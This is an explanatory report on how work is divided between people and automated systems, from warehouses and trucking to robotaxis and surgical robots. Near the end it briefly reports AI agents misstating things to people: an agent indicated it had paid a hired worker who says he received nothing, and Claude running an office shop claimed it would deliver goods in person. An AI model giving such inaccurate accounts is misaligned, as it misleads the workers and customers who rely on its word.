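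The levels and stages are better for describing a design than for predicting how well it will work. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved enough to understand the situation and step in. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years studying complex process control in realistic simulators, report that human factors models have been little help in predicting performance. Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the level descriptions.

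### When the machine is better at both jobs

Suppose a warehouse has one machine that can either plan or pick. In an hour, it can make 60 plans or 120 picks, while a person can make 1 plan or 100 picks. If each task went to whichever was faster at it, the machine would get both and the person would have nothing to do.

Giving both planning and picking to the machine because it is faster at each would waste the person's time, since the machine can't do both at once. The machine takes a minute to make a plan and could make 2 picks in that time. The person takes an hour to make the same plan and could make 100 picks in that time. If a warehouse needs 30 plans an hour, the machine can make them in half an hour and spend the other half making 60 picks while the person makes 100, for a total of 160. If the person made one of the plans instead, the machine would have time for 2 more picks but the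 person would make none, so the warehouse would lose 98 picks.

This division of work follows comparative advantage. The person does the job that requires giving up the least other output, even though the machine is faster at it. Fitts came close to the idea when he wrote that, for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient.

The result depends on machine time being scarce. If the company can cheaply add a second machine, and a third, picking no longer takes time away from planning. The company then only has to compare the cost of a pick. A person who costs $20 an hour and makes 100 picks costs 20 cents a pick. A machine that makes 120 picks an hour costs the same per pick at $24 an hour, and half as much at $12. In general, the person is cheaper only if

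*w*/100 < *c*/120,

where *w* is the hourly cost of the person and *c* that of the machine. With machines at $12 an hour, the person would have to cost less than $10. They would still have a comparative advantage in picking, because the output figures haven't changed, but this no longer guarantees them a job at their old wage.

In today's warehouses, unlike in the example, the computer that makes the schedule can't lift a bottle, so scheduling takes no time away from picking. The company does have to divide its money between planning software and picking robots. It uses software for planning because the software is good and cheap, and whether people do the picking depends on the price and reliability of the robots. Comparative advantage would matter more if the company had an expensive general-purpose robot that could do either job.

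### The ironies of automation

These methods all treat a task as unchanged when it moves from a person to a machine. Bainbridge studied how automation affects the people who do the tasks that remain. Her main examples come from process plants, where automatic controls handle normal operation and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. But manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the process may control it like a beginner when they have to take over. That happens when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The expert also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process,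 which someone responding to an alarm can't do.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

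Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because controls that compensate for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. Ironically, she added, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

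Warehouse supervisors who have not drawn up a schedule for years could have the same trouble when the software fails. Pickers differ because they only carry out the software's instructions. Bainbridge thought this kind of arrangement inappropriate, since the computer could operate a more reliable device instead of instructing a person. But no such device existed for most warehouse goods, so people's greater physical skill makes it possible to use them in this way.

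### Moving a task changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, turned this kind of observation into a general argument against function allocation. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a common name for lists like Fitts's. Dekker and Woods argue that allocating tasks by asking who does what can't work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to learn new skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and automation can get along.

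Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery. New equipment took over part of the monitoring of patients whose blood a machine was pumping, but it also created the job of setting up the equipment. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero and choose what would appear on the screen. The resulting display, which staff came to call the "normal" screen, let the team follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

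Automating easy tasks can upset a plan by making the remaining tasks take longer. Suppose a warehouse supervisor gets 20 problems an hour, of which 12 are easy and take 2 minutes each, and 8 are hard and take 7 minutes each. That is 80 minutes of work an hour. If software handles the easy problems and the hard ones still take 7 minutes each, the supervisor has a manageable 56 minutes of work. But the easy problems also kept the supervisor informed about what was happening on the floor. If each hard problem now takes 8 minutes because the supervisor has to find this out first, the total is 64 minutes and the backlog keeps growing.

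The list's defenders reply that an engineer can't decide whether to automate a particular task by asking how people and machines can get along. They treat the list as a scientific theory meant to explain designers' choices, not as a set of instructions. They say it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that designers give a task to the machine once the machine does it better than a person. They add that the list is simpler than later models and covers more kinds of work. They also point out that Fitts warned, more than thirty years before Bainbridge's article, that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill.

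The defence is stronger for the rule than for the entries. Software took over routing once it was better at it, as the rule predicts. But the rule doesn't explain why a company would use a robot that is slower than its staff, unless "better" includes "cheaper", in which case the designer needs to know prices as well as abilities. If defenders also revise the entries whenever machines improve, almost any division of work will fit the list. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making the list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

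### Designing for interdependence and workload

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) wrote that engineers had made little progress in more than 60 years on balancing roles between people and computers. Newer methods mostly try to answer both Dekker and Woods's question and the older one.

Interdependence-based design starts from how people and machines depend on each other. For each step of a job, the designer asks which people or machines can do it, which could help, and what information each needs about the other's work. For example, a picker might find that a bin recorded as full in the software is empty. The record must be corrected before the software sends someone else there. The picker needs to know whether to wait or move on, and the supervisor needs to know if this keeps happening. The designer might add a way to report the empty bin and an alert for the supervisor,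 which a list of what people and machines do best would not suggest.

Other methods let the division change during the work, for example by passing tasks to software when a person has too many. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) covers such changes in groups of people and autonomous machines. It draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternatives, and it adds trust, ethics and cooperation to what designers should consider. The supervisor's 64 minutes show one such trade-off. A rule that moves tasks according to workload has to account for what the person learns from doing them, or it may take away tasks the person should keep.

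Workers often know most about which parts of a task should stay with people. Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic capabilities framework*, developed a shared vocabulary so that workers, designers and roboticists could discuss this choice. The project grew out of work with an aviation organisation whose skilled staff do heavy metalwork and assembly. The researchers have so far tried the vocabulary with students and with roboticists, who used it to describe commercial robots, but not with the workers whose jobs would change.

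### Dividing the work without settling authority

A company that has measured output, errors and costs can use those measurements to decide how to divide next year's picking between people and machines. Analyzing stages and interdependence helps it see what else will change. None of these methods can determine whether faster delivery is worth making the job duller or more tiring. Somebody has to decide that before the company can call one division of the work better than another.

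The same division of tasks can come with different rights and responsibilities. Two warehouses could have identical software, robots and staff. In the first, pickers can refuse an instruction they think is unsafe, and a manager has to answer for any injury. In the second, a refusal counts against a picker's performance score. The Fitts list, the levels of automation and the comparative-advantage calculation would give the same result for both warehouses because they describe who does the planning and picking, not who can overrule a plan or who answers for it.

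*Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described how automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator in such a job may be accountable for a whole plant while the computer does nearly all the work. Bainbridge's findings suggest that the operator may be unable to take control when needed. That is a reason to change the job or the equipment, but it doesn't transfer the operator's responsibility to the computer.

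Fitts proposed the principle that, other things being equal, whoever is best informed should decide. Pilots know about ice on the wings and how much fuel is left, so they should make decisions on the spot, while air traffic controllers know about traffic over a wide area and should coordinate it. Under this principle, warehouse software would choose the order of the shelves, and the picker would decide whether a stack is safe to touch. But Fitts was dividing decisions between people, any of whom could be held accountable. If a program is the best informed, that may be a good reason to follow its advice, but a person still has to answer for the result.

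## What happens when software directs people who do the physical work?

Sparrow and Henschke base their forecast partly on workplaces where software already gives people their instructions, mainly Amazon's warehouses and long-haul trucking. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, time, monitor or evaluate people's work. A company can use software for only one of these purposes, and the evidence about assigning work differs from the evidence about monitoring it.

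### How an order moves through an Amazon warehouse

When goods arrive, a worker puts each item into a compartment with room for it and scans both so that the software records where the item is. Copies of the same product end up all over the building, which shortens the pickers' trips. If *n* copies lie at random points along an aisle of length *L*, a picker starting at one end walks *L*/(*n* + 1) on average to reach the nearest. In a 120-metre aisle, the average is 60 metres for one copy and 20 metres for five.

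After a customer places an order, the software chooses which copy of the item to take, groups it with other items stored nearby and gives the list to a picker. It also puts the stops in order, which is the delivery van's routing problem on a smaller scale. The picker walks to the location shown on a handheld device, takes the item and scans it, and the next location appears. In buildings where robots carry the shelves, the picker stands at a station and a screen shows which compartment to reach into. A packer then boxes the goods, usually in a box size the software has suggested.

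Workers still make the decisions that depend on seeing or handling the goods, such as how to lift a heavy item or whether a bottle has leaked. They don't choose what to fetch next, and they have limited control over their pace because every scan records a time. Sparrow and Henschke quote Noam Scheiber of the New York Times, who wrote that automation was "not so much replacing people with robots as making them resemble robots." Human managers decide how many people to bring in, what rate is acceptable and what happens to workers who miss it.

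Employers have also used software in disciplining workers. In a 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, which The Verge published the following year, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. One Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the system and denied that it dismissed anyone automatically. Amazon did not say how often supervisors used the override, so it is unclear whether they had effective control.

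### Work rates and injuries

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that had linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents. It said that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis invalid and that its injury rates had improved since 2019.

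The comparison with the industry average is a reason for concern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Warehouses differ in what they stock, how much their staff lift and how carefully they record injuries. A better test would compare similar workers in the same building under different target rates.

Software can also increase the strain without anyone moving faster. Suppose a picker spends 40 seconds walking to each item and 10 seconds lifting it, which comes to 72 lifts an hour. If robots bring the shelves and the wait between lifts falls to 5 seconds, the picker makes 240 lifts an hour and loses the rest that walking gave the back and shoulders. To protect the picker, a manager would have to limit the number of lifts as well as the speed of each one.

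### Who seems to be giving the order

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested how warehouse pickers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba respond when their work seems to come from a machine instead of a person. For 15 days, half the pickers scanned a barcode to get each list of items, and the other half received their lists from a human distributor. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

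Pickers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. They also worked 17.9 per cent more efficiently on a simple average, or 15.6 per cent after allowing for differences in workers, time of day and workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. The gain lasted beyond the first day. The experiment covered nearly 4,500 lists but only 50 workers, which the researchers caution is a small sample. A second experiment with different warehouse workers produced similar results.

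An algorithm set the work in both groups, so the experiment shows the effect of who appears to be in charge, not whether software assigns work better than people do. Workers may see a barcode reader as fairer because a person handing out lists could save the easy ones for friends. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the largest gains came from the workers most sensitive to fairness, which fits this explanation. But scanning a code also differs from dealing with a distributor in other ways, so perceived fairness may not explain the whole gain.

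One objection to minotaurs is that they subject people to arbitrary power. These pickers seem to have worried more about arbitrary treatment by a person. But they were judging how the company shared out the work, not how much work it demanded, and an algorithm can divide an exhausting workload evenly.

### When packers depart from the plan

Alibaba's packers used software that specified which items to pack, in what order and in which box, and was designed to minimise wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by choosing a larger box.

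The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the software lacks to find a better solution. For example, a packer may notice that a soft toy can be squashed into a corner. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow them exactly. For example, six items might fit into a small box only if a long bottle goes in first at an angle. A packer who doesn't see this, or doesn't want to spend time on it, will use a bigger box.

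The team wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages the packers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to a summary by the same researchers (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022).

Among the packages it targeted, the new algorithm cut the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and reduced average packing time by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

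These savings came from fitting the plan to the packers, so the software was not simply directing them. Where packers departed from the instructions, they showed that the instructions were impractical. They could also reject a box, and often did so for the packages where the plan was hardest to follow. Sparrow and Henschke expect people to defer to a system that is usually right, but packers following the instructions on the other 94 per cent of packages isn't evidence of undue deference, because most of those boxes were probably suitable. To detect automation bias, researchers would need to know how often packers followed an instruction that was wrong.

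A company could use the same predictions to find packers who often depart from the plan and discipline them. That might reduce deviations too, but it would discourage the ones that improve on the software's solution.

### Routes and surveillance in trucking

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke describe trucking software that assigns drivers their loads and routes, and sensors that send back data on speed, route and driving performance. Some systems penalise drivers automatically. They argue that such teams of people and machines have spread mostly because they are more feasible than the alternatives, but also because they reduce road deaths. Sparrow and Henschke give no figures for the reduction in deaths.

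A US law provides a partial test. In December 2017 it began requiring truckers to record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. Drivers may spend no more than 11 hours at the wheel within a 14-hour window, according to FreightWaves. The device made these limits harder to evade but, as Levinson points out in *'Data Driven' Review*, didn't change them. The device doesn't choose the driver's load or destination, so the law tests monitoring but not route assignment.

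The Department of Transportation had predicted that electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined what happened instead. The researchers measured compliance with the hours rules, crashes and unsafe driving separately, as they explain in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019).

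Compliance clearly improved. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6 per cent before the mandate to 3.8 per cent under light enforcement, then to 2.5 per cent under strict enforcement. Strict enforcement began in April 2018, when inspectors could take drivers without a device off the road.

After the federal government made monitoring devices mandatory in trucks, crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and 9 per cent among companies with 2 to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Unsafe driving violations rose at companies of every size, and rose more at small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before. Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* says only that the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes. The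 evidence that the mandate brought no safety gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused harm.

Scott and his colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from criminology called offence displacement. When monitoring prevents one kind of offence, people may commit another that is harder to detect. For example, a driver might have covered 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, but logged only the 11 hours allowed. With an accurate log, the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to cover the same distance in the permitted time. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles, so they have a reason to speed up.

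None of this measures deaths, the outcome that Sparrow and Henschke mention. FreightWaves reports that fatal crashes involving large trucks per 100 million truck miles rose by 5.4 per cent between 2016 and 2020, but many other things changed in those years, including traffic during the pandemic. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* quotes Robin Hutcheson, the head of the federal trucking regulator, defending the devices as "a tool that we believe to improve safety". She also said the agency wanted to understand why drivers become unsafe, which no logging device can show.

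The evidence from the mandate therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim about road deaths. The sensors that Sparrow and Henschke describe also record speed, so they might prevent the speeding that an hours log encourages, but drivers would be watched more closely. Better routes could also save lives by keeping trucks off dangerous roads. Testing whether they do would require comparing drivers who follow assigned routes with drivers who choose their own, under the same monitoring and pay.

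### Can instructions replace practised hands?

Pickers and truck drivers already know how to do the physical work that software directs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little experience of such work. The trial studied novices partly because of concerns that language models might help them acquire skills they could misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group had a human teacher.

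Few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The chance of success with a model was 0.79 times the chance without one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models reducing the success rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

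The researchers had expected many more people to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with the models and 12 per cent without. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favour the models slightly. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. This suggests that the advice helped people start and make progress, even if it seldom helped anyone finish.

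At least some of the novices' failures came from the planning, because the models often gave wrong answers on one task. Lack of physical skill may also have played a part. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the researchers suggest that demonstrations may convey tacit knowledge better than text. However, both groups did much better than expected on one task that experts thought would depend heavily on learning from a teacher, and people who used the models more didn't do better on it.

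The trial doesn't settle the question about practical skill because it had no group of experienced technicians for comparison. Both groups also had written and filmed instructions, so the trial tested the effect of adding a language model to the internet, not the effect of having instructions at all. The models didn't direct the novices, who decided for themselves what to ask. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

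The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones might give better advice or guide users more actively. Still, the low completion rates suggest that software can direct people effectively only if they already have the physical skills the job needs. This is easy to miss in the warehouse examples because most inexperienced pickers already know how to take a bottle off a shelf. If a job needs a skill that takes months to learn, a company can't get it done just by giving a newcomer better instructions.

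### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is the closest thing to a minotaur outside established companies. It lets AI agents hire people for tasks that need a body. An agent can search profiles, post a task, choose an applicant and manage the payment. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the site holds the client's money until somebody approves the work. The site adds an 18 per cent fee, so a client pays $118 for a $100 task, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*.

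The site attracted workers far faster than it attracted jobs. Soon after the launch, it claimed more than 81,000 registered people and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. On 20 February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active listings while the site advertised 539,000 registered workers, or nearly 1,800 people per listing. The homepage also displayed 12,049 "total bounties", but this figure seems to have counted places for workers across all past listings, and one listing can have many places.

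RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed jobs. A profile shows that someone signed up, not that anyone hired or paid them.

Most of the employers also appear to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The poster was labelled as human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. Users or the platform supply these labels, and nobody has verified them. More than half the listings (404) were already marked "cancelled", and the data couldn't show how many people had been paid.

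Only 48.5 per cent of the tasks required action in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent among listings that named an agent or bot and 44.7 per cent among those labelled human. That fits the idea that agents hire people to do physical work, but the 72 agent listings came from just 20 displayed names, which makes such comparisons fragile. Requests for repeated checks on the worker, for example, appeared more than twice as often in agent listings as in human ones, but the difference reversed when YeckehZaare removed the name behind the largest number of agent listings.

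The individual jobs are also less machine-led than the website's slogan suggests. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the task to try out the platform. The platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

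In another widely publicised job, an agent hired a Mexican content creator to release a captive lobster into the sea. The agent's human operators supervised the whole process and gave it information from photographs and videos. They said it made most of the decisions, including whom to hire from dozens of applicants. According to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, the system indicated that it had paid the man, but he said he had received nothing for two days' work.

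In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves when it asked. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The workers could do everything Claude asked, so the losses came from its management rather than a shortage of labor.

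### Whose authority is it?

The software has no authority of its own in any of these cases. Amazon's managers set the rate a picker must meet, and Congress required the logging devices. Anthropic could close its shop at any time. Clubic reports that under RentAHuman's terms, the client is responsible for what the agent does and must pay anyone the agent hires.

The software does more than pass on orders, though, because no manager decides that a particular picker should walk to a particular shelf at 10.15. A foreman also uses delegated authority to make many decisions that the owner never considers. But a picker can ask a foreman for a reason or an exception, and the company can hold the foreman responsible for a bad decision. If a handheld device sends the picker somewhere dangerous, the company has to name a person who is responsible.

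On RentAHuman, even the client who owns the agent may have little control over it in practice. Clients can let an agent choose the worker and assign the task, and never read the messages between them. They still have authority over the agent and are responsible for it, but they may not learn what it asked the worker to do until something goes wrong. Clubic warns that workers may also have less direct contact with the client, which would make it harder to dispute a payment or question an instruction.

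The Alibaba pickers worked harder under the same rule when it didn't seem to come from a person. An employer can therefore gain by having software deliver the same orders, because they look less like somebody's choice. A picker who thinks the lists are too long can't dispute them through the barcode reader and has to find the manager who decided how much work goes into a shift.

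## Where do people still make judgements for machines that move?

A driverless taxi reverses the arrangement in an Amazon warehouse. Software steers and brakes, and when something on the road is unclear, a person in an office can review the situation and advise the car. Surgical robots, household robots and mining trucks divide movement and judgement differently, and comparing them helps show what the division depends on.

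In remote assistance, a distant person responds to a query from the machine or suggests a course, while the machine still controls its own movements. In teleoperation, the person controls those movements directly.

### What a driverless car asks a person

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies what their remote staff do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Aurora's remote specialists advise a truck about problems such as an unusual road closure, much as a dispatcher advises a human trucker, but they can't steer or brake it. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it is supposed to stop somewhere safe.

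Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, uses a similar system. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, its software makes all real-time driving decisions and requests help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. A helper can suggest a path, but the software decides whether and when to take it. In one Waymo video, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

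Tesla lets its remote staff do more. As a last resort, they can drive a robotaxi at no more than 10 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that federal data suggest at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In one crash in July 2025, the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers.

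All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers. But his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on a helper's incorrect information and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can use its sensors to check a suggested path for cyclists, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong answer to a question that its own software couldn't settle.

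### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before a helper answers. The company also reported that requests per mile had fallen, but didn't give the rate.

Staffing figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put a rough upper limit on how often its cars can get human help. In February about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds and the helpers never paused, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate is presumably much lower, since helpers need slack for busy periods. This many helpers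 could not guide every car constantly, but a car could get help during many of its trips.

An older discrepancy shows why the definition matters. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who claimed in 2021 to have intervened around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements, or times the automated driving was switched off, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different events, and neither is a good guide to the cars of 2026.

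### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
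|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The self-driving cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 97 per cent for single-vehicle crashes to 48 per cent for rear-end collisions, which a self-driving car can't always prevent because another vehicle may run into it.

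The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. More importantly, the comparison covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human figures leave out freeways. Waymo did the analysis itself, but peer-reviewed papers describe the methods and the underlying data are public.

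The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its president described the result as "on a limited scale", and the institute wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per mile is falling.

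These crash figures are for cars with remote staff available. Waymo emphasises that the staff don't deal with imminent collisions, which would leave no time to ask for help. But they may keep a car out of a difficult situation, and the figures don't show their contribution separately from the software's.

### When the police change the rules

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day, another had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the crash rates above.

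Waymo had tried to fix the problem before California's freeway ban. It paused freeway rides in several cities in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after they failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway service elsewhere too, but its cars kept operating on California's city streets.

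In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a further recall on 20 November, which also covered junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. He points out that driving is partly social. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across every lane. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because he could guess what the officer wanted.

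A car could request help from a person, but Waymo says the wait averages "a matter of seconds". In five seconds a car covers 56 metres at 25 miles an hour and 145 metres at 65. It can stop while it waits on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane is far more dangerous. Waymo has a tool that lets remote staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

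### Who moves the surgeon's instruments?

Most operations described as robotic are teleoperated at close range. With the widely used da Vinci system, the surgeon decides where to cut and makes every cut from a console near the patient, looking at a magnified image and moving a pair of hand controls. The instruments inside the body copy the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale, and the system filters out tremor.

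Other systems carry out a step themselves. Some joint-replacement robots mill bone to a shape the surgeon has approved on a scan. This works partly because bone is rigid and the surgical team can hold it still or track its position. Soft tissue stretches and shifts as soon as an instrument touches it, so a plan made a minute earlier may already be wrong.

In 2022 a robot at Johns Hopkins University stitched together sections of intestine in living pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. In 2025 Axel Krieger, who had worked on that robot, and his colleagues reported a more flexible one. It performed part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting a duct and an artery in a sequence of 17 tasks. One machine-learning program used images to generate a verbal instruction, either the next task or a correction, and another converted the instruction into movements.

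The researchers tested this robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had seen in training. It completed the sequence on all eight without anybody taking over, though a person changed its instruments. It was slower than a surgeon and repeatedly had to correct its own mistakes. The corrections are encouraging because a robot that detects a bad grasp can recover before it cuts anything. But eight is a small sample. A robot that succeeded only 69 per cent of the time would still complete all eight operations in about one of every 20 such tests.

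Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with breathing. In a living person, cutting the wrong duct can cause lasting harm, and the surgeon can't pause a haemorrhage while someone studies the images. Even if a robot never cut the wrong duct, a doctor and a patient would still have to decide whether the gallbladder should come out.

### Robots with a person at the controls

An operator steering a humanoid robot typically wears a headset that shows the view from its cameras, and the robot's arms copy the movements of the operator's own. Teleoperation produces training data, and it can also let a robot do a job that its software can't. 1X, which began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, offered to have an employee guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

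Human help can make a robot demonstration misleading. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* reports that some systems presented as autonomous relied on such help, including Tesla's Optimus. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots mingled with guests while people helped to control them remotely. Such a performance provides almost no evidence about the robot's software.

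Viewers may overestimate a robot's skills even when it works alone. Bill Ray of the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that people who see a humanoid dance "subconsciously attribute other skills to it", such as climbing or throwing.

Teleoperation and remote assistance differ in how much human attention each machine needs. One Waymo helper on duty serves 43 cars. A person who steers a robot's arms through every movement can serve only one robot at a time, so an hour of household cleaning still takes an hour of human work, although the worker doesn't have to be in the house.

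### Trucks on a closed site

Driverless haul trucks have been in commercial use since 2008, when Komatsu's trucks began carrying ore at a copper mine in Chile, years before anyone could buy a driverless taxi ride. The trucks are so large that a mistake could easily kill someone, but the mine's operator can remove most of the difficulties that a driverless taxi faces in traffic.

The mine operator keeps out the public, maps the roads and fits other vehicles with equipment that reports their position. A central program assigns each truck to a digger and a route. If a truck detects an unexpected obstacle, it can stop until somebody checks. The mine loses some production, but the stopped truck doesn't hold up public traffic.

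The mine has automated the hauling, but people still operate most of the diggers because a digger has to force its bucket into broken rock whose size, weight and resistance vary with each scoop. A truck only has to park in the right place and drive away with the load.

### Four features of the job

| Case | Control of the surroundings | Need for contact | Time to ask for help | Cost of an error | Division of roles |
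|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining trucks | High: closed and mapped | Low | Usually plenty, because the truck can stop | Possibly fatal, but few people nearby | Machine drives; people supervise and dig |
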